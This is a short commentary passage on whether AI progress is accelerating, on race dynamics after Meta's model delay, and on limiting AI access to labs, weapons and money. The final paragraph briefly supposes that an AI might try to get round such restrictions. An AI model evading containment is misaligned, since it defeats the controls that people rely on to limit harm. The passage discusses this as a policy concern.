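Some people doubt that progress is accelerating as the argument predicts. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is a fair challenge to the claim that an explosion has begun, but feedback could still become strong once AI does a larger share of the research.

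Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can slow down alone, but it gives rivals no reason to wait. A company that fears losing its lead may not delay its next model.

Luuk would rather restrict what AI systems know and control than how intelligent they are. An AI with no access to laboratories, weapons or money could do much less harm, however well it reasoned. But an AI might try to get round these restrictions, so they are much more promising if progress stops well below the limits of intelligence.
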